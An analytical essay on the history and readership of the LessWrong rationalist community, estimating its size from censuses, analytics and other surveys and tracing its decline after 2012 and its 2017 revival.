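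The story appeared in instalments over five years, sometimes with long gaps, which gave fans time to argue about the plot. Many did so on LessWrong, where the discussion threads usually drew more than 500 comments, according to one member. Fans had to open an account to post their theories about the next chapter, which were easier first comments to write than ones about decision theory. Other fans met on Reddit. Eneasz Brodski turned the story into an audio podcast and later co-hosted The Bayesian Conspiracy, a podcast about rationality. The Bayesian Conspiracy brought 16 people to the 2023 census.

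Members also used the story to recruit. One wrote under the 2013 results that it was very good for recruiting. They told people who finished it and wanted more to try LessWrong.

Alexander had the impression that HPMOR brought in more women than other routes did. In the 2012 survey, 14 percent of respondents who had come through HPMOR were women, compared with about 10 percent of all respondents, a difference he considered minor.

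Yudkowsky published the last chapter of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* on 14 March 2015, and readers in many cities held wrap parties. The parties were an easy first meetup for fans who had only met other readers online, because everyone had finished the same book.

Yudkowsky could not sell the story because the characters belong to J. K. Rowling, so volunteers produced the printed copies. In 2018 Mikhail Samin ran a crowdfunding campaign for a three-volume Russian edition, which raised about 11 million roubles, then roughly $175,000, and paid for some 21,000 sets. In 2019 the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, which funds projects meant to protect humanity's long-term future, recommended a $28,000 grant to give copies to winners of mathematics olympiads, a small recruitment effort aimed at a few hundred very able teenagers.

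It is hard to say what share of HPMOR's readers went on to LessWrong, because the censuses could reach only those who did. They do show that many people found the story through the community. In 2012, 849 respondents had read at least part of HPMOR, but only 262 had found LessWrong through it.

Census responses from Russia are a rough check on whether the printed edition brought in readers. Russia had 22 respondents in 2013 and 20 in 2023, five years after Samin's campaign. Far fewer people took the later census, so Russia's share rose from 1.3 to 3.6 percent, which is consistent with the books having an effect. Still, 20 people is very few compared with 21,000 sets, although the census was in English and probably missed many Russian readers.

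### From reading to writing

Nearly half of the people who took part in the 2012 census had never written anything on LessWrong. Of the 1,167 who said how they used the site, 407 had no account and 138 had one but had never commented or posted. Another 356 had only commented. LessWrong then had two sections for posts, a less formal one called Discussion and a more prominent one called Main. Of the remaining respondents, 164 had posted in Discussion but not in Main, and 102 had posted in Main.

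A year later the census had 441 more respondents. The number who had never written anything rose from 545 to 805, and the number who had only commented rose from 356 to 495, but the number who had posted in Main rose only from 102 to 103. A year is a short time to go from a first visit to a long essay, and some of the newcomers may have written one later, but the site was gaining readers much faster than writers.

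Newcomers have had plenty of guidance. *Open Thread Winter 2024/2025*, one of the general discussion pages that LessWrong opens every few months, invites them to introduce themselves and say how they found the site. It suggests starting with the Highlights, a short selection from the Sequences, and then looking for a nearby meetup.

The people who arrived were mostly young. About 40 percent of the 2012 survey respondents were students. *2022 Survey Results* reports that the average age stayed at 27 in the surveys from 2009 to 2014 and reached only 28 in 2016. If the same people had answered every time, the average would have risen by seven years, so younger people must have kept arriving while older ones left or stopped answering. *2022 Survey Results* concludes that LessWrong was probably a community that people find and then age out of.

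### Meetups

Yudkowsky had hoped in 2009 that people like him could find ten others in any city. The 2012 census had one American respondent for every 484,000 people in the country. At that density, a metropolitan area would need nearly five million people to contain ten respondents. Readers certainly outnumbered respondents, and they clustered in places such as the San Francisco Bay Area. That made it easy to hold regular meetups there but left readers in smaller cities with few people to meet.

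In the 2012 census, 320 respondents, or 27 percent, had been to a meetup. In 2013, 159 went regularly and 307 had gone once or a few times, which together is 28 percent. In 2023 the combined share was 40 percent, and 63 people had organized a meetup. The 2023 census was much smaller and drew more heavily on committed members, so meetups may not have become more popular among readers in general.

In a 2024 call for organizers, Alexander wrote that his readers had meetup groups all over the world, but that many people who were vaguely interested did not try one until he promoted the groups on his blog. After learning this, he began promoting them twice a year. Local volunteers offer to host, and he publicizes the meetups to all his readers at once, including many who have never used LessWrong.

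Some members now take part mainly offline or on other platforms. About a quarter of respondents to the 2023 census found the link somewhere other than LessWrong, most of them on the chat service Discord. Sixty-six said meeting other members in person was part of their everyday life "all the time", and 97 had been to a Secular Solstice, a rationalist winter ceremony of songs and speeches.

### Workshops and jobs

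Julia Galef, Anna Salamon, Michael Smith and Andrew Critch founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) in Berkeley in 2012, as a spin-off from Yudkowsky's institute. Its instructors teach techniques based on psychology, mathematics and decision theory at workshops lasting several days. Yudkowsky later regretted leaving this kind of practical training out of the Sequences.

CFAR reached far fewer people than the website. By late 2013, 105 census respondents had attended a full workshop and another 40 had taken a single class. The centre says it ran about 60 workshops between 2012 and early 2020. If 30 people attended each one, total attendance was about 1,800, including repeat visits.

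The organisers also sought out particular kinds of people. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, paid for a scholarship that sent selected Estonian students to the workshops. CFAR taught classes for the Thiel Fellowship, which pays young people to work on their own projects instead of going to college. At the end of 2016, CFAR announced that it would shift its main focus from helping general readers think better to improving the thinking skills of people working to reduce the danger from AI. It began to offer a revised programme in 2025. Apart from any effect the training had, several days with instructors and other participants could lead to friendships and jobs.

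The best figures on how people came to work on AI risk are from Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving. In 2020 and 2023, its staff surveyed people they thought were doing the most promising work on global catastrophes, including those AI might cause. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong, published some of the results in an appeal for donations. The staff asked about many possible influences, then had each person choose the four most important. Of about 350 participants in 2023, about 45 chose Yudkowsky's writing and 40 chose the rest of LessWrong, though some may have chosen both.

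More respondents chose 80,000 Hours (about 125), an effective altruist group that gives career advice, or university groups (about 90). By then, many people were entering the field through organisations set up for that purpose. Eli Rose, who worked on the survey at Open Philanthropy, warned that such respondents are bound to be people these influences had helped. People who read LessWrong and went into another line of work, or were put off the subject by it, had no chance to answer.

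### A campus in Berkeley

The community also has a permanent meeting place in Lighthaven, a campus of about 30,000 square feet in downtown Berkeley that Lightcone runs and rents out for conferences and longer programmes. Outside organisations ran almost all of the events there in 2025, its busiest year so far. The campus cost about $3.6 million to run that year, including $1 million in mortgage interest, and earned about $3.2 million. Lightcone covered the difference with donations.

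Lightcone organized two events of its own at Lighthaven in 2025. One was LessOnline, an annual conference for bloggers and their readers, which drew more than 600 people in its second year. Yudkowsky and Alexander attended, as did writers from outside the community, such as the economist Scott Sumner and the physicist Michael Nielsen. According to Lightcone, the event led the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to decide that he was a rationalist. He had long been close to the community, and four people in the 2012 census had found LessWrong through his blog, Shtetl-Optimized.

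The second event was meant to produce more writers. Its announcement, *The Inkhaven Residency*, argued that many talented people were not practicing as much as good essays require, unless the practice also served a social media strategy. Residents therefore had to publish a blog post every day in November. Forty-one writers paid to take part.

Inkhaven's writers produced about 212 of LessWrong's 748 posts that November, or 28 percent. (Lightcone's appeal misprints the year as 2026.) If all 41 had published every day, they would have written 1,230 posts, so most of their work probably appeared elsewhere. Their LessWrong posts averaged 50 karma, compared with 27.8 for everyone else's, and included 11 of the month's 20 highest-scoring posts.

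About 5.2 percent of Inkhaven posts reached the top 20, compared with 1.7 percent of other posts. That is three times the rate, although Lightcone concluded that Inkhaven posts were only about twice as likely to get there. The scores do not show how much the programme improved anyone's writing, because the residents were people willing to pay for a month of writing and Lightcone's staff wrote posts alongside them. Even so, the scores show that a few people can change what readers find on the site. One regular felt that the front page had become "corporate" by September and was much more varied two months later.

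### Recommendations from language models

Chatbots are a new source of visitors. In the same appeal, Lightcone Infrastructure estimated that "hundreds to thousands of people" a day were coming to LessWrong because chatbots recommended it for discussions of AI. Even 500 a day would be more than 180,000 visits a year. The estimate is loose, and Lightcone did not say how many of these people came back or opened an account.

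People also use language models to write posts for LessWrong, which makes it harder for moderators to spot promising newcomers. The volume of new submissions more than tripled in 2025, and much of the content broke the site's rules on AI-generated text. Rejections jumped in March, which Lightcone blamed on an unusually sycophantic version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Lightcone rebuilt its moderation tools and cut the time spent processing submissions by about 40 percent. Moderators still read the queue to avoid turning away people who might become good contributors.

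## How large did the readership become?

Analytics software counted about 4.2 million LessWrong users in 2025. The 2024 census, the latest with published results, had 279 respondents. The community's size is between those numbers, and much closer to 279.

### What the figures count

If someone reads three essays on a phone at lunch and two more on a laptop that evening, Google Analytics, the software LessWrong uses, will record five pageviews and two sessions, one for each visit. It will normally also record two users, because it counts browsers and devices rather than people. If the reader clears the laptop's cookies, the small files that identify a returning browser, and returns on that laptop the next day, they will count as a third user.

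Pageviews are a good measure of how much people read, but one devoted reader can produce hundreds in a month. A yearly count of users avoids that problem, but it counts a daily reader the same as someone who followed a link and left after ten seconds. Both counts can miss people who block tracking software or read the same posts on GreaterWrong, an alternative site.

Visits and users can move in opposite directions. The traffic analysts at Similarweb estimated that Reddit's website had 13 percent fewer visits in October 2026 than a year before, according to IBTimes UK's *Reddit's Estimated Visits Fell 13% in October* (2026). Reddit had just reported 16 percent more weekly users for the third quarter. Both figures can be right, because Reddit included its app and Similarweb did not, and because one person can visit many times in a week.

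The number of active commenters, meaning accounts that post at least one comment in a given period, is closer to a count of participants. It leaves out silent readers, who made up nearly half of the respondents to the 2012 census. It can also count one person more than once. One man appeared twice in a ranking of LessWrong's hundred most prolific authors because he had posted under two names. The census counts people rather than accounts, but the number of respondents depends heavily on who heard about it.

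### Traffic from 2009 to 2026

LessWrong had a public visit counter, SiteMeter, for its first few years. According to *LessWrong web traffic data?*, the site removed it in November 2013 because of problems with the service. The site had also used Google Analytics since its test version opened, but those figures were private until January 2017, when a reader obtained the daily totals and published graphs of them.

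From 26 February 2009 to 3 January 2017, Google Analytics recorded 52.2 million pageviews in 19.7 million sessions, an average of about 18,200 pageviews and 6,900 sessions a day. Readers viewed between two and three pages per session on average. Traffic rose until early 2012 and then generally declined, with a small upturn at the end.

*History of Less Wrong*, a page on LessWrong's own wiki, puts the site's peak traffic at "over 15,000 pageviews a day", which is less than the average of 18,200 for the whole period. Since traffic rose and then fell, the busiest months must have been well above that average. The wiki's number may come from SiteMeter, or it may date from an early year and never have been updated.

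One reader interpreted the graphs as showing that pageviews were no lower at the end of 2016 than in 2010, although people were commenting less. If so, anyone who judged the site by its comments would have underestimated its readership.

The figures after 2017 come from Lightcone, which published them in its appeals for donations. *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*, its 2024 appeal, reported that activity on almost every measure was four to five times the 2017 level and about twice the old site's peak. Many measures had been higher in 2023. Lightcone also counted about 20 million additional users and 70 million additional visits to posts since 2017, or three to four visits per user over as much as eight years. Regular readers open hundreds of posts, so most of the others must have opened one or two.

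A year later, Lightcone reported about 4.2 million users and 22 million pageviews for 2025, or roughly 60,000 pageviews a day. The site had nearly twice as many users as in previous years and about 65 percent more sessions and pageviews. Lightcone called 2025 the site's biggest year yet, at least by traffic and engagement.

These two appeals are not fully consistent. If 22 million pageviews were 65 percent more than in 2024, the 2024 total was about 13.3 million, or 36,000 a day. The old site averaged about half that, 18,000 a day, and its peak was higher. Pageviews in 2024 were therefore probably less than double the old peak, though posts or comments may have doubled.

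Lightcone was asking readers for money, so it had a reason to present its traffic favourably. But it warned them that AI agents, programs that browse the web on someone's behalf, had made Google Analytics much less reliable. It thought the reported increase was probably about twice the real one. Halving the increase gives a little over 3 million users and around 17.7 million pageviews for 2025, or 48,000 a day, which is still more than two and a half times the old site's average.

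Other websites have the same difficulty. The Wikimedia Foundation's *The New Era of Wikimedia Traffic* (2026) concludes that fewer people are reading Wikipedia and its sister projects, but that the foundation cannot determine exactly how many fewer. Automated visits inflated the count for several years, and then the foundation changed how it identified them. Search engines and AI assistants also give people information from Wikipedia without sending them to the site. LessWrong essays can likewise reach people through chatbot answers, which pageview counts don't include.

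The only figures for 2026 seem to be outside estimates, which do not include total visits. Similarweb (2026) ranked LessWrong 38,129th among the world's websites in January, with an average visit of 2.98 pages and 3 minutes 47 seconds. By April it had risen to 33,916th, but the average visit had dropped to 3 minutes 20 seconds. In both months, more than 40 percent of visitors left after a single page. These estimates show no sign that the site lost its larger audience in early 2026, but a site's rank also depends on traffic to other websites.

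### Why census turnout is a poor measure of size

Census turnout followed a very different course from traffic. The years below are when people took the census. The 2013 and 2014 results each came out the following January.

| Census | Respondents |
|---|---|
| 2009 | 166 |
| 2011 | 1,090 |
| 2012 | 1,195 |
| 2013 | 1,636 |
| 2014 | 1,503 |
| 2016 | 3,083 |
| 2017 | about 300 |
| 2020 | 61 |
| 2022 | 186 |
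| 2023 | 558 |
| 2024 | 279 |

Survey turnout is a poor measure of the community's size. It doubled between 2014 and 2016, fell 98 percent by 2020, and then grew ninefold in three years, while traffic showed no such swings. Turnout peaked in 2016, after four years of declining traffic, because that year's organizers distributed the survey far beyond LessWrong to reach the diaspora, the writers and readers who had moved to other blogs and social networks.

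Survey turnout also depends a lot on how hard the organizer works at publicity. *2022 Survey Results* reports that 172 of the 186 responses arrived in the first week and only four in the last two weeks. The organizer of the 2023 census advertised it in one place after another, watching for new responses in the day or two after each announcement, and got three times as many responses as in 2022. When he put less effort into publicity in 2024, turnout halved.

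The organizers have also not always tried to count the same people. In *2025 Unofficial LW Community Census Request for Comments* (2025), the organizer wrote that the census should cover much of the diaspora as well as users of the site. When the census opened a month later, its announcement, *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey*, also invited people who considered themselves only "rationalist adjacent". A larger turnout in 2025 could therefore mean only that the organizer had reached a wider group of people.

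Each census also seems to reach a different part of a larger group. Only 31 percent of those who answered a 2023 question about earlier censuses had taken one, although half of that year's respondents had found the community at least five years before. Some of these longtime members had had few chances to take one, because the censuses between 2016 and 2023 were small and irregular. Still, the earlier censuses evidently missed many longtime members.

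### From visitors to regulars

One clue to the number of engaged readers is the traffic to a popular post from the old site's best years. In 2012 the most upvoted post in LessWrong's history was a critique of Yudkowsky's institute by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. According to a comment under *2012 year in review*, it had 9,334 unique pageviews that year. A unique pageview is a session in which someone opened the page at least once, so a person who returned the next day counted twice.

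Most regular readers would probably have opened a post that prominent. If so, the site had at most about 9,000 regular readers in 2012, not counting any that Google Analytics missed, and that year's census reached at least one in eight of them.

A survey of another audience gives a better estimate for recent years. Scott Alexander's *ACX Survey Results 2024* covers 5,981 readers of Astral Codex Ten (ACX). Of these, 736 identified with LessWrong without qualification, and another 2,536 "sort of" did. More firm LessWrong members took Alexander's survey than had taken LessWrong's own census a few months earlier.

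The overlap between the two surveys allows a rough estimate of total membership, including people neither survey reached. In 2022, about 48 percent of LessWrong census respondents had also taken that year's ACX survey. If the same share of all LessWrong members took the 2024 ACX survey, its 736 firm members would imply a total of about 1,500. The total would be about 6,800 if it included those who "sort of" identified with LessWrong.

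Both totals are probably too low. People who answer one long survey are more likely than others to answer a second, so the share of all members who took the ACX survey was likely smaller than 48 percent. If it was 24 percent, the totals would double to about 3,000 and 14,000.

| Layer | Rough size | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Browsers and devices in a year | 3 to 4 million | Google Analytics for 2025, with and without the correction for bots |
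| People who identify at least loosely with LessWrong | 7,000 to 14,000 | ACX survey of 2024 and its overlap with the census |
| People who identify with it firmly | 1,500 to 3,000 | The same |
| Census respondents | 279 to 558 | Censuses of 2024 and 2023 |

Reading time provides a separate check. At three pages a visit, 60,000 pageviews a day make about 20,000 visits. If each lasts as long as Similarweb estimated for January 2026, people spend a total of about 1,300 hours a day on the site. Respondents to the 2023 census said they spent an average of 15 minutes a day there, so about 5,000 people like them would account for all of that time. Passing visitors must account for some of it, so the number of people who read that much is probably lower. The visit lengths are estimates and people misjudge their own habits, so 5,000 is only a rough upper limit, but it is hard to reconcile with tens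 of thousands of daily readers.

A computational physicist who has criticized the movement reached a similar figure by comparing surveys, charitable pledges and forum subscriptions. He estimated that about 10,000 people were in some sense part of either the rationality community or effective altruism, then rounded this up to 20,000 to allow for people who take part on and off. Even 20,000 people would be about one in 400,000 worldwide.

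### Other communities by the same measures

The size of LessWrong's readership is easier to judge by comparison with other online communities, many of which run similar voluntary surveys. The Rust Survey Team's *2025 State of Rust Survey Results* (2026) and *State of Haskell 2025 results* cover users of two programming languages, of which Haskell is the more academic and less widely used. Cheng (2024) published answers from users of effective altruism's main discussion site in *Data from the 2023 EA Forum user survey*. The table gives the number of respondents to each survey.

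| Survey | Respondents |
|---|---|
| LessWrong census, 2023 | 558 |
| EA Forum user survey, 2023 | 609 |
| Haskell survey, 2025 | 1,413 |
| Effective altruism survey, 2024 | 2,078 |
| ACX survey, 2024 | 5,981 |
| Rust survey, 2025 | 7,156 |

By this measure, LessWrong is about the size of the EA Forum and well under half the size of the community around Haskell. Alexander's blog has more than ten times as many respondents as LessWrong, so one of the community's best-known writers has a much larger audience than its main website. Some of these surveys had better publicity than others, so small differences mean nothing. Views are also a poor guide to participation. Between 2024 and 2025, views of the Rust survey rose by half, from 13,564 to 20,397, while the number of people who finished it fell from 7,310 to 7,156.

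Up to early 2017, LessWrong had five to ten times as many pageviews and sessions as the EA Forum. It averaged about 6.6 million pageviews a year between 2009 and 2016. That is roughly eight times the yearly rate of the personal website of Gwern Branwen, an essayist and long-time LessWrong contributor, which had about 8 million pageviews in total between 2010 and 2020. LessWrong had hundreds of authors, so its audience was not extraordinary, though it was large for a site about reasoning.

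LessWrong's readership is tiny compared with that of a general discussion site. According to The Next Web's *Reddit's impressive 2012 stats* (2012), Reddit had 37 billion pageviews that year, more than 5,000 times LessWrong's yearly average. A single Reddit page, on which Barack Obama answered users' questions, had more than 5.5 million pageviews, almost as many as all of LessWrong in an average year. The programmers' forum Hacker News is a fairer comparison. Lightcone estimates that it receives almost a hundred times as many submissions a day as LessWrong.

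Reddit subscriber counts give the same order as the surveys, with LessWrong smaller than effective altruism and Alexander's readership larger than either. Around 2024, the Reddit group for LessWrong had about 7,500 subscribers, the one for effective altruism 27,000 and the one for Alexander's blog 64,000. A group opposed to car-centred cities had 443,000. These counts are only a rough guide to readership, because subscribing takes one click and many people never return. The group for Alexander's blog also hosted political arguments for several years, which drew in outsiders.

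### Inflow and exits

A simple model helps in judging explanations for these numbers. Each year some people join a community and some leave. If the number who join equals the number who leave, its size stays the same. The number who leave is the size of the community multiplied by its exit rate, the share of members who leave in a year. So for a community of steady size:

size = inflow / exit rate

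As a hypothetical example, if 400 people join a community each year and 20 percent of its members leave, it will settle at 400 / 0.20 = 2,000 members, because 20 percent of 2,000 is 400, the number who join. Doubling the number who join to 800 would raise the settled size to 4,000. Halving the exit rate to 10 percent instead would have the same effect, because members would stay twice as long on average.

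The community takes time to reach its steady size. With the same invented numbers and no members at the start, it would have about 1,340 members after five years and 1,790 after ten. After seventeen years, LessWrong's age in 2026, it would be within 3 percent of its steady size of 2,000. The membership might have been small in 2012 because the community was new, but that is a weak explanation now unless members stay much longer than this example assumes.

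The 2023 census suggests that roughly 13 percent of members leave each year. A quarter of respondents had found the community within the past two years, half within five and three quarters within ten, which is almost exactly the pattern a community of constant size would show at that exit rate. The true rate is probably higher, because the census overrepresents committed members. The estimate also assumes steady inflow, which has varied a good deal over the years. At 13 percent, a community of 1,500 to 3,000 firm members would need only about 200 to 400 newcomers a year to maintain its size.

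Inflow depends on how many people come across the community and what share of them join. In 2025 LessWrong had at least 3 million users by the corrected count. If 200 to 400 of them became firm members, that is fewer than one in 5,000. The real share is higher, because many users were bots, second devices or people looking up a single fact, but it would have to be far higher still for lack of exposure to be the main limit on growth. In recent years, then, the community has stayed small mostly because so few of the people who find it join, or because those who join don't stay longer. Exposure mattered more in the early years, when traffic was much lower.

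Word of mouth can change the result, because inflow then grows with the community. Friends accounted for 11 percent of members in the 2023 census. If they bring in the same share of new members, they replace about one in nine of the people who leave a community of steady size. They would have to recruit about nine times as many to sustain the community on their own, and any more would make it grow even without new readers from popular essays or stories. The census may undercount friends' influence, since someone whose friend lent them HPMOR could have named the story instead.

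The model also helps distinguish lasting causes from temporary ones. Suppose a scandal drives 500 people out of the invented community of 2,000, but afterwards 400 people still join and 20 percent of members still leave each year. Five years later, the community will have recovered to about 1,840 members. A scandal keeps a community small for longer only if it also deters newcomers or makes members leave sooner in the years that follow.

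## Why did LessWrong's activity fall after 2012, and what revived it?

Accounts of LessWrong's decline give different starting dates because they refer to different things. Traffic began to fall in early 2012, and many core members stopped posting around 2013, according to *History of Less Wrong*. Ruben Bloom's *A brief history of LessWrong* (2019) places the decline in 2015 and 2016, when the number of people posting and commenting dropped steeply.

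### The order of events

People have blamed the decline on Yudkowsky's absence, rival blogs, jobs in the Bay Area, neglected software and hostile comments, though several of these came too late to have started it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Spring 2009 | Yudkowsky ends his near-daily essays |
| February 2010 | He begins HPMOR |
| Early 2012 | LessWrong's traffic peaks |
| 2012 | CFAR opens in Berkeley |
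| February 2013 | Scott Alexander opens Slate Star Codex |
| Around 2013 | Many core members stop posting |
| 2015 to 2017 | Posting and commenting fall sharply |
| December 2016 | Administrators switch off downvoting |
| September 2017 | The rebuilt site opens for testing |

The end of Yudkowsky's essays is a more likely cause of the decline than his fan fiction. New readers had a large archive to work through, but he was adding little to bring them back once they had finished. An EA Forum entry attributes the decline partly to his switch to fan fiction "around 2013", but he had begun HPMOR three years earlier, and traffic kept rising for about two years after he started it. The story was also one of the main ways people found the site, so it probably delayed the decline.

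Yudkowsky also withdrew from the discussions. An early version of *History of Less Wrong* claimed that he stopped taking part between June and October 2013, prompting many others to leave. Later editors deleted the claim and gave other reasons: his institute had enough support for him to concentrate on research, the Bay Area community was growing, and prominent writers wanted blogs where they didn't have to ask whether a subject was allowed. Either version could explain why writers left in 2013, but not why traffic was already falling.

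Alexander's departure also came after the peak. He published his first post on Slate Star Codex on 13 February 2013, according to Rice's timeline. A commenter later recalled that Alexander had given LessWrong's norm against discussing politics as one of his reasons for starting the blog, where he could also write about psychiatry and medicine. Other writers went to Tumblr or Facebook, where they could post a passing thought without deciding whether it was good enough for Main, LessWrong's more prominent section.

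The move to the Bay Area fits the events of 2013 well. One member explained in 2015 that they could go weeks without meeting anyone who was not at least close to the community. To discuss an idea with rationalists, they could wait for a party or for their roommates to come downstairs, instead of writing an essay for strangers to judge. Even a few such moves could have mattered, because only 102 respondents to the 2012 census had ever posted in Main. If twenty of them had found better company offline, the site would have lost a fifth of that group.

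The software made other problems harder to fix, but it had been awkward from the start, so it can't explain why a growing site began to shrink. Trike Apps, a company that donated programming time, maintained a modified copy of Reddit's code from 2008. One volunteer spent four to six hours trying to add a page that would let administrators see who had voted on a comment, and gave up when he realized he would need another ten to fifteen.

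Moderators badly needed that information. For years one user created fake accounts, used some to upvote the others, and then downvoted large numbers of comments by people he disagreed with. A former moderator said he could ban these accounts but could not reverse their votes or find fake accounts that never commented. He estimated that the user could replace a banned account in about ten seconds.

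Another member recalled that the site's political arguments had been lively until the mass downvoting began, after which they all became arguments about downvoting. A third remembered 2014 as more political than 2013 or 2015. If that is right, the political arguments were at their worst after Alexander had left, and they help explain the later fall in participation more than the earlier one.

Ordinary criticism could also discourage people. A commenter on Anders_H's *Clearing An Overgrown Garden* (2016) wrote that the site was drying out because its culture was so negative, and that Yudkowsky had complained of people searching his posts for anything wrong. In the 2016 survey, "unwelcoming" tied with "too much theory" as the most common complaint about the community at its peak. Each came up only 12 times, in answers that one person had sorted by hand, so we can't tell from the tally how many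 people left because they found the community unwelcoming.

Administrators disabled downvoting on 1 December 2016, according to Rice's timeline. Participation recovered only when the new site opened almost ten months later, which suggests that downvotes were not the main thing keeping people away. However, many of the people whom downvotes had driven off were no longer looking at LessWrong by then.

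None of these explanations accounts very well for the first drop in traffic. The end of the essays at least came early enough to have caused it, though its effect would have had to build up over about three years. Gaps between HPMOR chapters may also have contributed, and comparing the publication dates with daily visits could test this.

### Did the community shrink or move?

The best evidence on whether LessWrong's members kept reading and talking elsewhere after the site's activity fell comes from the 2016 census, whose organizer sought out the diaspora. The census ran from 24 March to 1 May, according to *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis*.

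The survey asked how often people read various blogs. The table shows how many called themselves regular readers of each, as a count and as a percentage of those who answered.

| Blog or page | Regular readers |
|---|---|
| Slate Star Codex | 1,137 (63.7%) |
| Thing of Things, by Ozy Frantz | 363 (21.2%) |
| Yudkowsky's Facebook page | 325 (18.6%) |
| LessWrong | 239 (13.4%) |
| Overcoming Bias | 206 (11.8%) |

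Slate Star Codex had nearly five times as many regular readers as LessWrong, and even Yudkowsky's Facebook page had more than LessWrong. Of the 2,030 people who said how often they commented on LessWrong, 1,718 had not done so in the past year, and only 24 had commented more than once a week.

The organizer concluded that the community had migrated rather than declined. The survey only partly supports this. Turnout doubled, but perhaps only because he reached people whom earlier censuses had missed. Some respondents also had not moved from LessWrong. Slate Star Codex had introduced 241 respondents to LessWrong, and more than half of all respondents had never had a LessWrong account.

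The survey also asked whether people would consider rejoining LessWrong. Of the 1,646 who answered, 557 said yes and 205 said yes under certain conditions, many of which amounted to the site having something worth reading. Another 668 said they had never left, although only 353 had listed themselves as active on the site. The organizer thought some of them had taken the question to mean the whole community rather than the site.

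The community seems to have kept many of its readers but lost its common meeting place. Alexander's blog took over part of that role and kept growing. He took it down in June 2020 after learning that a New York Times reporter planned to publish his full name, and in January 2021 he opened its successor, Astral Codex Ten, on the newsletter platform Substack. His readers now hold regular meetups in about two hundred cities. But he alone decides what appears on his blog, unlike on LessWrong, where anyone who earned enough karma could post.

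### Close it or save it

By late 2015 some members were ready to close the site. *LessWrong 2.0* (2015), a proposal for the site's future by a regular who wrote as Vaniver, quotes Alexander's description of all but a few of the remaining users as a "pack of unquiet spirits" haunting a place its founders had abandoned. Vaniver had asked many of the prominent writers who had left whether they would come back if everyone returned at once. All who replied were sorry that the site had faded and were interested in returning together.

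Vaniver thought that LessWrong might have faded because it had served its purpose, like a booster rocket that falls away after lifting its payload. Yudkowsky's institute had funding and publicity, so he could do research instead of writing essays to attract support. Readers, too, eventually have to stop reading about self-improvement and start practicing it. Vaniver also suggested that by 2012 people had said most of what there was to say about rationality, and that nobody was sure what the site should cover next.

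Vaniver also blamed free riding. Yudkowsky had hoped in 2009 that many causes would share the work of teaching people to reason. Vaniver thought the groups behind those causes had recruited from LessWrong and written little for it in return. He made an exception for CFAR's staff, who were among the most frequent contributors left from the early days, though he thought CFAR was right to keep some distance from the site.

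Vaniver saw three jobs for a website: to gather the community's news and writing, to help newcomers learn, and to announce meetups. He thought LessWrong was doing all of them badly. Its map listed a group in Brussels among the five meetups closest to his home in Austin, Texas, because many local groups had moved their announcements elsewhere. He thought Reddit would be better for collecting links and a wiki for teaching. In his view, LessWrong should either become good at all three jobs or close to new posts and comments and remain as an archive, and he leaned heavily towards the second option.

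The replies were mixed. One reader, who had been to meetups in Paris, liked having everything in one place, said they probably wouldn't bother with several sites, and refused to join Facebook. Another reader doubted that any redesign would work without a charismatic leader who wrote good posts, but conceded that such a person might turn up only after a redesign.

A year later Anna Salamon, one of CFAR's founders, argued for saving the site in *On the importance of Less Wrong, or another single conversational locus* (2016). She believed that humanity's survival was in doubt and that the community had a real chance of helping, but only if its members built on one another's thinking. That required what she called a single conversation, in which people would share terms, reply to one another, treat some arguments as established, and point out errors, expecting the author to correct them or answer.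 She thought this was much easier when everyone could assume that the others had read the same things. LessWrong had once hosted such a conversation, and nothing had replaced it.

One commenter replied that good essays still reached people through the network of blogs, citing the recent essay "Crony Beliefs." Salamon answered that spreading was not enough, because people also had to know that others had read the essay. This is hard even in a small group. If each of five people at a gathering has an independent 80 percent chance of having read an essay, the chance that all five have read it is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. Even when all five have read it, a speaker who doesn't know this will have to explain it again.

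Another member pointed out that the scattered network was also hard for outsiders to enter. A friend had asked how to tell rationalists about a book. Posting on LessWrong no longer reached many of them, so the friend needed an insider to tell people about it.

A harsher critic questioned whether rationalists were wise enough to justify reading mainly each other, and suspected that they were favouring their own group. Somebody replied that economists mostly cite other economists, and that this had not ruined economics. The comparison is weak because economists also have to satisfy journals, universities and governments, while LessWrong's users mostly answered to one another. But Salamon's argument lets people read outsiders, as long as they bring what they learn back to the same place.

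Strong writers like to be independent, and some thought LessWrong should link to their blogs instead of asking them to post on the site. One commenter warned that if writers posted in both places, search engines might rank the LessWrong copy above the original and treat the small blog as spam.

The same thread also dealt with who was in charge, which few users knew. Salamon proposed making Vaniver "benevolent dictator for life", a half-joking title that programmers give to the leader of a software project. Others agreed, and Vaniver, who had leaned towards closing LessWrong, became responsible for reviving it.

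### A paid team and new software

Vaniver backed Oliver Habryka, who began working on a new version of the site in 2017 and soon ran the project with Ben Pace. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, granted $80,000, and a supporter gave another $10,000. LessWrong had relied on volunteers and donated hours, and now had full-time staff for the first time.

Habryka thought that any online forum gets worse unless someone has the time, money and authority to keep fixing it, and that for years nobody at LessWrong had all three. He had put off working on the site for several months because he vaguely expected another project, Arbital, to solve the problem. His explanation for why the site did not recover is persuasive, but the same neglect had not stopped it from growing before 2012.

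Alexander doubted that better management would be enough. In a comment that Habryka reprinted, he argued that Yudkowsky had a rare ability to make decision theory, ethics and self-help feel like parts of one subject. Other people's posts on these topics seemed unrelated, and readers complained that they were dull or crackpot. Good writers became embarrassed to post on the site and went elsewhere, leaving newcomers who had not heard of its poor reputation. Alexander thought the plans to revive the site addressed this vicious circle but ignored what had started it.

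Habryka agreed with much of this but thought that clumsy posts were normal in any place where people learn, just as physics undergraduates have naive ideas about research. From interviews with leading users, he estimated that people took three to six months to feel comfortable commenting often and six to eight months to feel comfortable posting often. He therefore wanted to let beginners write without showing everything they wrote to everyone. Users would post to their own pages, and moderators or members with high karma would promote the best work to the front page.

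The team replaced all the Reddit code. According to LessWrong's guide for developers, the new site used Vulcan, a toolkit that divides a website into separate packages that programmers can turn on or off. Habryka said he could now add a feature such as link posts in an afternoon. On the old site, getting permissions and hiring a contractor would have taken three weeks, and the contractor would then have had to learn the code.

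A public test of the new LessWrong site began on 20 September 2017. *LW 2.0 Open Beta starts 9/20* promised a vote afterwards among users with more than 1,000 karma, and warned that LessWrong would probably become an archive if they rejected the new design. *Leaving beta* explained that the move would go ahead unless more than half of the votes were against it. The voters did not block the move, and the new site took over the old address in 2018.

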